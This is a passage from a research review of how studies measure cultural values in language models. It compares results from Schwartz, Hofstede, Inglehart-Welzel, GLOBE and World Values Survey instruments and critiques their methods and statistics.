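A study that uses a language model as its only judge could overestimate how well questionnaires predict behaviour. In Contreras's study, self-descriptions of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. The sample is too small to establish why. The study measured chatbot habits, not cultural values, so applying the result to value surveys is an inference. Abstract values such as tradition are arguably harder to observe in a conversation than caution or response length, so a stronger correlation for them would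 be surprising.

### Failed questionnaires or values that depend on context

These low correlations could mean that questionnaires do not measure values in language models, or that models have values but express them differently in different contexts, as people partly do.

The main evidence against questionnaires comes from scales that are internally consistent but predict little. Contreras's self-description scales had excellent alphas but almost no relation to behaviour. Song and colleagues found a similar contrast when they told models to answer as members of demographic groups, such as older or left-wing people. The resulting changes in PVQ-40 scores resembled real differences between the groups, with an average similarity of 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1. The similarity was only −0.03 for changes in the probabilities of the responses. A model can evidently give the questionnaire answers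 expected of a group without becoming more likely to write what the group's members would agree with.

Context may explain why models' questionnaire answers and choices differ. People's questionnaire scores and choices also correlated only modestly in *Knowing But Not Doing*, and social psychologists have long known that attitudes and behaviour diverge. Models' answers aren't arbitrary either. In *STONIC*, ratings predicted choices in every configuration with usable data. The effect of pressure was also repeatable, since three versions of the pressure prompt, from mild to extreme, changed Qwen3-Max's priorities in similar ways (average correlation 0.84).

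Context can explain almost any disagreement after the fact, so it is a useful explanation only if researchers can predict which values a context will bring out. So far they can do this when the prompt names the value or assigns a role. They cannot yet predict in general how the values expressed in dilemmas will differ from those in questionnaires, as the conflicting results for conformity show.

The evidence partly supports both readings. A model's ratings of concrete responses predict its choices between them fairly well, so some of its preferences carry over across formats. Its ratings of abstract portraits predict its free text and probable responses poorly, so a questionnaire profile is not a reliable forecast of the advice the model will give. It is unknown whether models are worse than people in this respect, because none of these studies had people write their own answers to the situations.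 There is therefore no human figure to compare with the 0.037 between the PVQ-40 and free text.

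## What studies using one framework say when compared

Most claims about a model's culture come from studies that each used only one framework. These studies agree that models lean towards tolerance, equality and care for others, but disagree about which country a model most resembles, and sometimes even about whether it is closer to the United States or China.

### Tolerance and care for others

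Tao and colleagues found that GPT models clustered near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the Inglehart-Welzel map. In 2026, Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the test with models from American, European and Chinese developers. All ten models they could place fell in the self-expression half of the map. Their average position, (2.97, 0.59), was only 0.39 units from the one Tao and colleagues reported.

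The models were widely scattered, with a typical model about 2.1 units from the average. GPT-4o-mini, at (6.05, −1.72), was 7.1 units from Qwen2.5-3B, at (1.81, 3.96). Six models were on the secular-rational side and four on the traditional side. Some of the scatter is noise from the wording and tone of the prompts. The developer's country did not predict a model's position, as three Qwen2.5 models from the same Chinese company ranged from −0.60 to 3.96 on the secular axis. Being in the self-expression half doesn't make a model Western, because several Latin American countries are there too.

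Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. They asked each model every question 20 times and took its most common answer. For each respondent and question, they then calculated

agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

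and averaged the result over the questions. Across the ten models, agreement was highest with Swedes and lowest with Bulgarians. The gap was 0.09, or about half a step on a six-point scale. It was larger than the gap between any two groups defined by income, education or religion, although the models also agreed more with richer, better educated and less religious people.

The ranking of countries uses the survey's 21 Schwartz items and its questions about trust, climate change and gay rights. Sweden's first place therefore reflects more than Schwartz's values. On the Schwartz items alone, a respondent's country explained less of the variation in agreement for most models. High agreement can also come from cautious answers. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the highest overall agreement, at 0.745 and 0.708, and both tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never far from anyone's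 answer.

Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the 40-item portrait questionnaire to Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models rated benevolence and universalism highest. They rated power and achievement lower, and DeepSeek's ratings of these two were especially low, which Segerer interprets as a sign of collectivist culture. However, the estimated difference between DeepSeek and the other models is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from −5.28 to −0.10. Nearly all societies rank the values in the same general order as the models did, so that order does not link the models to any particular country.

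### The United States or China

*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* used Hofstede's Values Survey Module. For each of six models, Luther and Brown collected 20 sets of answers at a high temperature, averaged them, and calculated scores on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. They measured a model's distance from the United States and from China by adding up the absolute differences between its scores and each country's. In English, with no nationality in the prompt, five models were closer to the United States. GPT-5 was 76.75 points from the United States and 222.75 from China. DeepSeek-V3.1, despite its Chinese developer, was 76.25 points from the United States and 245.25 from China. Only GPT-4 was closer to China, at 127.75 points, compared with 191.75 from the United States.

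GPT-4's match with China depends almost entirely on one dimension, long-term orientation, which accounts for 61 of the 64 points by which GPT-4 was closer to China. Without that dimension, the two distances would be nearly equal, at 121.75 and 118.75.

The published country scores also change. The distances above imply a score of 91 for American individualism, but *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) used a revised score of 60, similar to Japan's. GPT-5's individualism score of 85 is 6 points from the older American score and 25 from the revised one.

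GPT-4 appeared more Western in *CDEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 2,953 two-option questions based on Hofstede's dimensions. It chose the option with high power distance only 24% of the time, but its power distance score on the Values Survey Module was 57.5 out of 100. When Wang and colleagues divided 98 countries into a "Rich & Western" group and all others, the models they compared were closer to the "Rich & Western" average. However, the models' percentages and the countries' scores mean different things, so a model that chooses the individualist option 60% of the time is not necessarily as individualist as a country with a score of 60.

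In a third study, *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how well models imitate people from different regions, not the models' own positions. They had models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as a person from the United States, China or an Arab country, then checked whether the answers put the three regions in the right order. GPT-4 misplaced the United States on all six dimensions and China on only two. Chance could explain this apparent link between GPT-4 and China. A random order would put each region in the right place a third of the time. If the dimensions are independent, random orders would misplace a given region on all six about 9% of the time, and on two or fewer about 10% of the time.

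On GLOBE, the country whose scores were closest to the models' changed with the question format. Karinshak and colleagues gave American and Chinese models both rating items and open questions, such as whether bonuses should depend on merit, and a panel of language models scored the open answers. The table shows the average difference per dimension between the Chinese models' scores and those of human managers, calculated from the published averages.

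| Chinese models' answers | Difference from Chinese managers | Difference from American managers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.82 | 1.14 |
| Open answers | 0.87 | 0.66 |

The Chinese models resembled Chinese managers in their ratings but Americans in their open answers. The American models' ratings were about equally far from those of Chinese managers (1.61) and Americans (1.68). Karinshak and colleagues suspect that habits in using the scale distorted the ratings. For instance, GLM-4 gave higher ratings than the other three Chinese models on all nine dimensions.

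### The results side by side

| Framework | Study | Models | Reported leaning | Nearest countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inglehart-Welzel | Tao and colleagues | GPT models up to GPT-4o | Self-expression | English-speaking and Protestant European countries; Finland for GPT-4o |
| Inglehart-Welzel | Nguyen and Ahmad | Ten, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Self-expression; divided on the secular axis | No common neighbour |
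| Schwartz | Segerer | Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 | Benevolence and universalism over power | Not calculated |
| Schwartz, with other survey questions | Wightman and colleagues | Ten, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Closer to richer, better educated and less religious people | Sweden, among 29 European countries and Israel |
| Hofstede, questionnaire | Luther and Brown | Six, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 | Mostly individualist, with low power distance | United States for five, China for GPT-4 |
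| Hofstede, played nationalities | Masoud and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 | Weak match with the real order of regions | GPT-4 imitated China best |
| Hofstede, two-option questions | Wang and colleagues | 17 models from 2023 | Low power distance, cooperative, long-term | "Rich & Western" group |
| Hofstede, requests for advice | Kharchenko and colleagues | Five, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 | Long-term, cooperative | Not calculated |
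| GLOBE | Karinshak and colleagues | Four American, four Chinese | Differs between ratings and open answers | For the Chinese models, China by ratings and the United States by open answers |

The label "Western" is much more reliable as a broad contrast than as a guide to a particular country. Models are on the self-expression side of the map, closer to rich Western countries than to the rest, and closer to Sweden than to Bulgaria. Some of the changes in the last column reflect different lists of countries rather than real disagreements. Wightman and colleagues' list did not include the United States, and Luther and Brown's did not include Sweden.

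The studies also differ in their models, dates and prompts. Tao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and asked for one person's views, while Luther and Brown set it to 2 and rewrote many of the questions to ask about "the average person". GPT-4o, one of the few models that appear in several rows, was close to Finland on the map, closer to the United States than to China on Hofstede's module, and prosocial on Schwartz's questionnaire. These results are compatible, but they are too general to show that the three instruments measured the same disposition.

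Individualism should be the easiest dimension to compare, since the frameworks agree most closely about it in human societies. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that three recent models were more individualist than World Values Survey respondents in the same countries, by an average of 0.76 points on a five-point scale. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *CDEval*, by contrast, GPT-4 chose the individualist option only 56% of the time, ranging from 44% on questions about work to 63% on questions about the arts. The two studies differ in topics as well as models, and a benchmark with more questions about work would have made GPT-4 look more collectivist.

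### Long-term orientation

The models' preference for the long term does not fit the label "Western", because long-term orientation in Hofstede's data is much more typical of East Asia than of the United States. The distances that Luther and Brown report imply scores of 87 for China and 26 for the United States. Yet GPT-4 chose the long-term option in 77% of cases in *CDEval*. Kharchenko and colleagues asked five models for advice on dilemmas, either in the role of someone from one of 36 countries or in that country's language. Over 80% of the answers favoured the long term. The assumed nationality made almost no difference, since the correlation between a country's score and the share of long-term advice was between −0.11 and 0.08 for all five models.

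On Hofstede's own questionnaire, most models appeared much less long-term. GPT-5 scored 45, GPT-4o 43 and DeepSeek-V3 only 29, although GPT-4 scored 96. Part of the explanation is in the formula:

long-term orientation = 40 × (m13 − m14) + 25 × (m19 − m22) + a constant

Items 13 and 14 ask how important it is to do a service to a friend and to be thrifty, with 1 as the most important. Item 19 is about national pride, and item 22 is about whether persistent effort is the surest way to results. A model that rates helping a friend one step more important than thrift loses 40 points. The questionnaire therefore lowers the score for an answer that a helpful assistant is likely to give, whereas the two-option questions and dilemmas raise the score for planning ahead. For example, one *CDEval* question asks whether long-term job satisfaction matters more than immediate perks.

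The scores also depend on the constant, which Luther and Brown set to 44 to centre the scores of all their models and prompts. Most of GPT-5's score of 45.25 is the constant, and its answers contributed only 1.25 points. The halfway point between the United States and China is 56.5. If the constant were 14 points higher, GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 would all change from closer to the United States to closer to China on this dimension.

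Americans score higher than Chinese on GLOBE's future orientation, which includes planning and investing in the future (5.31 versus 4.73 in the scores that Karinshak and colleagues used). The order is reversed on Hofstede's long-term orientation. A model that always recommends planning ahead would therefore look American on GLOBE's dimension and East Asian on Hofstede's. This discrepancy probably reflects what the instruments count as "long-term" more than an East Asian element in the models' values.

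### Debate statements

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models do reflect the values of the country where they were developed. Four models scored 281 statements from Kialo, a debating website, from −2 to +2 on Hofstede's dimensions, based on what agreeing with each statement implies. Agreeing that governments should push for 100% renewable energy, for example, counts as +2 for long-term orientation. The researchers then asked the same models whether they agreed with the statements. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 answered in English, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 in Chinese.

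The American and Chinese pairs differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people on all six dimensions. However, this comparison used only the statements that the two pairs had answered differently, which exaggerates the gap. Suppose the pairs agree on 50 of 60 statements about power distance, and the Chinese pair takes the more hierarchical side on six of the other ten. If each answer counts as +1 or −1, the gap is 0.40 on the ten disputed statements but only 0.07 on all 60.

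The scores for all relevant statements give a less tidy picture.

| Dimension | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Masculinity | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
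| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

On every dimension, the two American models differ more from each other than the American average differs from the Chinese average. DeepSeek-R1 also does not fit the pattern, with low power distance and the highest indulgence of the four models. Negru and colleagues suggest that it may capture a different side of Chinese culture, or that its developers had international users in mind. The first explanation would be hard to disprove, because almost any result could count as one side of a large country's culture.

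Language accounts for some of the remaining difference. On long-term orientation, GPT-4.1 and Qwen 2.5 both scored 0.18 in English, and in Chinese they scored 0.64 and 0.73. They seem far apart only when GPT-4.1's English score is compared with Qwen 2.5's Chinese score. The Chinese text came from Google Translate, and no Chinese speaker checked it.

The study used the tested models to label the statements, but this alone could not have created the gap between the pairs, because all four models' answers were scored with the same labels. The labels do affect what the gap means. For example, preferring that Britain stay in the European Union rather than accept a hard Brexit counts as uncertainty avoidance, though it could equally be a political opinion. Four human annotators checked a sample and confirmed about 95% of the judgements of relevance, but their own scores for power distance, individualism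 and masculinity differed by more than a point on average.

The study shows that these four models disagree about some public questions, and that the disagreements tend to follow Hofstede's country differences. If the six dimensions were independent, all six would match by chance only once in 64 times, but some statements count towards several dimensions, so the evidence is weaker than that. With only two models per country, the study also cannot separate the effect of national culture from the habits of particular companies. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), which used moral questions from the World Values Survey and the MFQ-2, concluded the opposite, that American values persist in Chinese models. American and Chinese models also made nearly identical choices in *Knowing But Not Doing*, which is further evidence against a general national divide.

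### Socially approved answers

The common leaning may not come from culture. Companies train chat models to be helpful, polite and fair, and such models would give many of the same answers as people who want to make a good impression. Both would favour equality over hierarchy, cooperation over competition, planning over impulse and kindness over power. These answers would put a model on the self-expression side of the map, lower its power distance score and raise its benevolence score, even if it had no stable cultural disposition.

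In response to an item about success and impressing others on Schwartz's questionnaire, DeepSeek wrote, "As an AI, I don't have personal goals". Gemini also denied wanting to impress people, but chose "a little like me" because it reasoned that its developers evaluate its performance. The two models described themselves similarly but gave different ratings. The difference that Segerer interprets as collectivism may reflect different views of how an AI system should answer a question about ambition. This could also explain why DeepSeek R1 seemed collectivist on this questionnaire but close to the American models on several of the debate dimensions.

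The leaning may also depend on the model having to choose an answer. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of 60 *CDEval* questions without the answer options. For five-sixths of them, it presented both sides and expressed no preference. A slight preference for the more acceptable option could produce a high score when the model has to pick one, but would hardly show in its ordinary answers.

Social approval and Western culture overlap as explanations, because approval varies between societies. Accepting homosexuality makes a good impression in Sweden but not in many other countries, so a model trained to give acceptable answers may have learned what is acceptable in the West. The two explanations differ most where Western countries do not score highest on the approved answer. Two such cases are long-term planning, at least on Hofstede's dimension, and competition. The United States scores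 62 on masculinity, above the middle of the scale, yet all five models in the advice study preferred cooperation to competition. In both cases the models gave the approved answer rather than the American one. This is only weak evidence for social approval, because none of these studies measured how acceptable people find each answer.

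## Studies that gave the same models more than one framework

Studies that give the same models two frameworks under the same conditions avoid most of the differences in models, dates and prompts that complicate comparisons across single-framework studies. There are few such studies, and their main results compare each survey with human data, or with itself under other prompts, rather than with the other survey. Khan and colleagues, for example, used Hofstede's dimensions to rate cover letters and the World Values Survey for opinion questions, so their two sets of results are not comparable. Some of the published tables still contain enough figures to estimate roughly how well the surveys agree.

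### Early models in 13 languages

Arora and colleagues tested three early multilingual models, mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, on fill-in-the-blank sentences made from Hofstede's module and the World Values Survey. For each of Hofstede's six dimensions and each of 11 World Values Survey topics, they correlated the models' scores in 13 languages with the human scores of the matching countries. They also correlated the models' scores with one another.

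| Correlation across 13 languages | Hofstede | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Models with people, range | −0.44 to 0.38 | −0.38 to 0.50 |
| Models with people, average | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| One model with another, average | 0.24 | 0.45 |

With 13 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, and none of the 51 correlations with human scores did. Both surveys therefore support the conclusion that these models did not reproduce the differences between countries. Arora and colleagues did not compare the models' scores on one survey with their scores on the other, so the results do not show whether the surveys agreed about the models. Two sets of scores can both be unrelated to human data whether or not they are related to each other.

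The models agreed with one another more on the World Values Survey, probably because most of its topics have many more questions than the four used for each of Hofstede's dimensions. Part of this agreement may come from the translations, because all three models were given the same machine-translated sentences. An odd word in the Bengali version, for example, could have shifted all their Bengali scores in the same direction.

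### Irrelevant changes of context

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT Schwartz's portrait questionnaire, Hofstede's module and a personality inventory. They asked the questions in contexts unrelated to values. In one experiment, they put a short conversation about chess, history, a poem, grammar or a joke before each question. In another, they used the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on one of six kinds of music. In a third, they formatted the question itself as a chat message, a configuration file, or Python, C++ or LaTeX code. They repeated each questionnaire 50 times in every context, with the answer options in random order.

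| What changed | Schwartz's values that shifted significantly | Hofstede's dimensions that shifted significantly |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of conversation | 10 of 10 | 6 of 6 |
| Format of the question | 10 of 10 | 6 of 6 |
| Wikipedia paragraph | 9 of 10 | 4 of 6 |

Scores on both questionnaires depended on context. A conversation about jokes, for example, produced a higher indulgence score than one about grammar, and C++ code produced lower scores for benevolence, universalism and self-direction than a chat message did.

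Kovač and colleagues argue that these shifts are far larger than changes in people, as measured by Cohen's d (the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation). The largest d in the human studies they cite was 0.53, for changes that included eight years of early adulthood, while the largest for ChatGPT was 5.86. But the human standard deviation measures variation between people, while ChatGPT's measures variation between its answers to shuffled versions of one questionnaire, which may be much smaller. If ChatGPT's standard deviation were 0.1 on a six-point scale, a d of 5.86 would be a shift of only about 0.6 points. The result shows that context has a systematic effect, but not that ChatGPT's values changed ten times as much as a person's.

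The study also does not test whether related scores on the two questionnaires move together, which is the most important comparison here. If a model has a general leaning that context can shift, they should. For instance, a context that raises Hofstede's indulgence should also raise Schwartz's hedonism. The study could have correlated the two across its 16 contexts. Significant shifts on both questionnaires could occur whether or not the related scores move together.

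#### Agreement about which models follow instructions

Kovač and colleagues also told a range of models to express particular values and measured how well they complied. The score is

controllability = average score on the requested values − average score on the others

with all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The best result was 0.68 on Schwartz's questionnaire but only 0.28 on Hofstede's. This does not necessarily mean that Hofstede's values are harder to express. His formulas subtract answers from one another, so a model reaches the top of a dimension only by choosing opposite ends of the scale on paired items.

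Based on each model's best score, controllability on the two questionnaires correlates at 0.89 across all the models in the published table, mainly because the weakest models scored close to zero on both. Among the six models that scored above 0.5 on Schwartz's questionnaire, the correlation is −0.44. Six models are too few for a firm estimate, but the drop shows how differences in general ability can look like agreement between frameworks. A study of values could report a high correlation for the same reason if it included several models that were unable to follow the questions.

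### Ten models, two surveys and 11 languages

In the largest of these studies, *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) gave ten models all 24 scored items of Hofstede's module and 39 items from the World Values Survey. The models, since replaced by newer ones, included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen. They were tested in 11 languages, each representing a country or region: Brazil, China, Egypt and other Arab countries, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Native speakers checked the translations.

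Each question came in four versions. Three were in the local language: one with no role, one that asked for the perspective of "a human", and one that asked for the perspective of, say, a Brazilian person. The fourth asked for the national perspective in English. The researchers ran every version 12 times, varying the temperature and the general instructions to the model, so the total was

10 models × 4 versions × 11 countries × 63 items × 12 runs = 332,640 responses

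The main analysis leaves out the version without a role because the models sometimes answered as people and sometimes as machines. An average of such answers represents neither position. When asked how important leisure is, for example, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining that an artificial intelligence doesn't need leisure.

#### Results on each survey

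Rigouts Terryn and Bulté first checked whether the models' answers varied between countries in the same way as people's. They did this separately for Hofstede's six dimensions and for 23 questions of the World Values Survey, after dropping 16 items that had little variation or yes-or-no answers. The table shows the average correlations across the 11 countries.

| Prompt | Hofstede | World Values Survey |
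|---|---|---|
| Local language, "a human" | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, national perspective | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, national perspective | 0.53 | 0.44 |

On both surveys, naming a nationality in the prompt helps more than changing the language, and the English version works best. The surveys therefore agree about the prompting method, but a model could produce this result without having any cultural position of its own.

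On Hofstede's module, the models reproduced his published country scores suspiciously well. With the English national prompt, the average correlation with those scores was 0.78 for individualism, 0.66 for indulgence and 0.62 for power distance. For the same dimensions, Gerlach and Eriksson found no correlation above 0.28 in real people. The models' answers may reflect well-known ideas about national character, or the published scores themselves, rather than how people in each country actually answer. The 11 countries also include both the United States and China, which makes it fairly easy to rank them on individualism.

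#### The pull towards four countries

The study is best known for finding that the models' answers resemble those of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, whichever country the prompt names. For each prompt, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté correlated the models' answers to the 23 questions with the average answers in each country. The correlations with these four countries averaged between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the country and the type of prompt. The next highest average was 0.39, for Brazil. When the models answered in English as Indians, their answers correlated at 0.72 with Americans' answers and 0.67 with Germans', but only 0.20 with Indians'. Only the prompts for an Arab perspective moved the models' answers clearly away from those of the four countries.

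This result comes entirely from the World Values Survey, so the study does not show whether the pull also exists on Hofstede's dimensions. Repeating the analysis with Hofstede's module would require comparable scores on all six dimensions, but each published score includes a constant that Hofstede did not disclose. Luther and Brown calculated distances between models and countries on the module, but they had to choose the constants themselves. Human answers to the individual items would solve this problem, and Gerlach and Eriksson collected such answers for three of the six dimensions.

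Even on the World Values Survey, the pull is narrower than a list of four countries suggests, because people in those countries answer these questions similarly. A model that resembles one of the four will usually resemble them all, which is how Rigouts Terryn and Bulté explain Japan's presence. Ten of the 23 questions ask whether acts such as abortion, divorce or casual sex are justifiable, and the researchers chose those ten because countries differ widely on them. On homosexuality, the models averaged 8.7 out of 10, compared with 4.6 for people. A single tendency towards tolerance could therefore account for much of the pull. Two of the ten questions, on homosexuality and abortion, are also used in the Inglehart-Welzel map, so the results partly repeat earlier findings from the map.

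#### Neutral on one survey and progressive on the other

The models seemed progressive on questions about sex and relationships but close to neutral on five of Hofstede's six dimensions. This apparent disagreement comes largely from the scale, which makes considerable differences look small. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté rescaled each dimension so that −1 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores the formula allows. The models averaged 0.17 on individualism, which is about 48 points, since the formula allows scores from −280 to 280 before its constant is added. The published scores of the United States and China differ by 71 points, which would be only 0.25 on the rescaled dimension.

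Long-term orientation combines thrift with persistence, and surveys can differ in which they emphasise. When the models were asked to choose up to five of 11 qualities that children should learn, they included determination in 74% of answers and thrift in 3%, compared with 35% and 33% for people. A survey that emphasises persistence will therefore make these models look more long-term than people, and one that emphasises thrift will make them look less so.

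#### A rough comparison of the two surveys

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté report the average answers to both surveys for each nationality but do not correlate the two surveys. The next table uses these averages to correlate acceptance of homosexuality with each of Hofstede's dimensions. The models' figures are averaged over all ten models and the three prompt types. Egypt is missing because the survey did not include the question there, which leaves ten countries.

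| Hofstede's dimension | Correlation for people | Correlation for models |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Indulgence | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Power distance | −0.79 | −0.26 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Masculinity | 0.04 | −0.69 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.01 | −0.25 |

For individualism and indulgence, the two surveys correlate about as closely in the models' answers as they do in people's. This is the closest the published results come to direct agreement between the frameworks. But tolerance also correlates with low masculinity and long-term orientation in the models' answers, while in people it is at most weakly related to either. The nationalities that the models portray as tolerant are also more cooperative, more far-sighted and less hierarchical. They seem to have most of the socially approved qualities at once, much like the "halo" pattern found in research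 on simulated personality. The same halo could partly explain the convergent correlation of 0.73 for individualism.

With ten countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant, so the smaller differences between the columns may be due to chance. The comparison concerns how models portray different nationalities, not the models' own leanings.

#### Possible uses of the open data

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté have published all the responses, which would allow a better test. A researcher could divide the scores on each survey into model effects, country effects and interactions, much like the GYROval scores. The model effects describe how one model differs from the others whatever the nationality, so they are closer to a model's disposition than the country effects are. Correlating the model effects on individualism with those on tolerance would show whether the two surveys rank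 the ten models alike. Gemini 1.5 Pro's results weakly suggest that they might, since it scored markedly higher than the average model on indulgence and gave the most accepting answers of any model on abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex and sex before marriage.

The researcher could also estimate reliability by comparing the scores from one half of the 12 runs with those from the other. With several traits from each survey, the researcher could then check the criteria of the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The main limitation would be that there are only ten models, including three GPT models and two Claude models. The researcher also could not place the models on the Inglehart-Welzel map, because the data lack most of its ten questions.

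### Both surveys in closed and open formats

Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, varied both the framework and the question format. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, answered the ten map questions and Hofstede's 24 items as a married, well-educated man of 52 from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. The questions came in four formats: the original answer options, the options in reverse order, a statement on which the model had to take a clear stance, and the same statement with an invitation to respond freely. GPT-4o then converted the written answers into survey options. The researchers checked 200 of these conversions by hand and agreed with 96%.

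For the map questions, they report the percentage of agreement with the country's answers, with partial credit for near misses. For Hofstede's module, they report the rank correlation between the model's and the country's scores across the six dimensions. The table shows averages over the five models, prompted in English.

| Country and survey | Original options | Reversed options | Clear stance | Free expression |
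|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, map questions | 69% | 71% | 60% | 72% |
| Germany, Hofstede | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Bangladesh, map questions | 73% | 73% | 78% | 72% |
| Bangladesh, Hofstede | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| United States, map questions | 59% | 55% | 69% | 67% |
| United States, Hofstede | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Written answers improved the match with the United States on both surveys. When the models had to take a clear stance, they became less like Germans on the map questions but slightly more like them on Hofstede's module, and the reverse was true for Bangladesh. Of the 30 changes from the original options to a written format (five models, three countries and two written formats), 19 went in the same direction on both surveys, where chance would give about 15. So the format did not affect the two surveys in the same way, except perhaps for the United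 States.

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models are closer to human cultures when they can answer freely. As evidence, they report that a written format gave the best match in two-thirds of the cases on Hofstede's module. But two of the four formats were written, so a written format would give the best match in half of the cases by chance. They also report more significant correlations between countries for the written formats. But with only three countries, a model that guesses will put them in the right order one time in six.

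A more basic problem with the Hofstede correlations in the table is that the order of a country's six scores depends partly on undisclosed constants, a different one for each dimension. For example, adding 50 points to every country's power distance score could move it from the lowest of a country's six scores to the highest. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté avoided this comparison for that reason. The negative correlations for Germany may reflect the constants more than the models.

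The change of format also altered the content of the two surveys in different ways. The written version of a map question was a general claim, such as "Abortion is always justifiable", while that of a Hofstede item was a claim about a nation, such as that pleasant colleagues are of the utmost importance to Germans. A model could judge the claim about abortion by its own leaning or its role, but it would need to know about Germans to judge the other. Both claims also state an extreme position, which makes disagreement more likely than neutral wording would.

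The Bengali results for the map questions are unusable. In the published table, all 15 Bengali figures for the last three formats repeat the English figures for the format before each one, which is almost certainly a copying error. The English results do not have this problem.

### Survey items relabelled as moral foundations

Some researchers connect two frameworks by relabelling the items of one survey in the terms of the other. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (Howard, Su and Fraser, 2026) did this to study models that interpret images. The models were shown the same person in different religious, national or economic settings and listed the values they attributed to that person. GPT-5.4 sorted these values into six moral foundations. The researchers compared the results with two human surveys, the MFQ-2 and the World Values Survey, across 4.8 million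 responses.

The World Values Survey does not measure moral foundations, so Howard and colleagues used three language models to assign its items to them. Each model classified each of 239 items under one of the six foundations or "none", and marked whether agreeing with the item indicated more or less of the foundation. Howard and colleagues kept the 88 items that at least two models assigned to the same foundation. Fleiss' kappa for agreement among the three models was 0.70.

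Howard and colleagues then tested the labels on human data by comparing scores from the relabelled items with MFQ-2 scores for 15 countries that had results from both surveys. Purity, loyalty and authority had rank correlations of at least 0.84. Although the labelling models had agreed with one another fairly well, the other three foundations correlated weakly or even negatively, and the researchers dropped them.

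Kappa measures whether the judges read an item in the same way, while the correlations measure whether people's answers to the item go together with their answers to the questionnaire it is supposed to match. For example, the question of whether it is justifiable to avoid a fare on public transport sounds like it is about fairness, but people's answers may depend on how they feel about the buses.

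#### Agreement that the labels assume

A researcher who relabels one survey's items with another framework's values, without testing the new labels on human data, may be assuming the agreement they want to establish. Suppose they assigned some World Values Survey items to Schwartz's conformity and tradition, then found that a model was conservative on both frameworks. If both scores came from the same answers, the model would have completed only one survey, and any response bias or misreading would affect both scores equally.

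Overlapping items produce a correlation even when there is no trait to measure. If two scales are averages of k items each, s of the items are in both, and all the answers are unrelated and equally variable, the expected correlation is

r = s / k

Two six-item scales that share three items would correlate at 0.50 across models that answered at random. If they shared all six items, they would correlate at 1, even if the scales had different names.

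Howard and colleagues avoid this error because separate groups of people answered the two surveys, but their test has other limits. With 15 countries, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.84 runs from about 0.57 to 0.95. The three foundations that passed may also lack discriminant validity, because a general difference between traditional and secular countries could produce all three high correlations.

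The test also covers only countries, but the study applies the labels to religious and income groups too. One of the study's main findings is that the models reverse the relation between income and respect for authority found in the World Values Survey. Nobody has checked the labels behind this finding against the MFQ-2 for income groups, and values can relate to each other differently across smaller groups than across countries.

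The labels could also work in people but not in models. The models in this study attributed values to a person in an image and answered neither survey, so the correlations of 0.84 describe agreement between two human surveys. To test the labels in models, researchers would have to give the same models both the original MFQ-2 and the relabelled items and compare the scores. Results for other labelled texts are discouraging, since few of the value labels that Han and colleagues checked matched the values of people who identified with the texts.

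## Evidence from simulated respondents

A correlation between two surveys across only 20 language models is very imprecise. Researchers can get many more cases by having a single model answer both surveys as hundreds or thousands of different people described to it, then correlating the surveys across these personas. With 1,000 personas, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.35 would run only from 0.29 to 0.40.

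Such a correlation describes the model's picture of people, which is different from its own values. The model's score on a survey when it plays persona p is a sum of three parts:

score = default + effect of persona p + error

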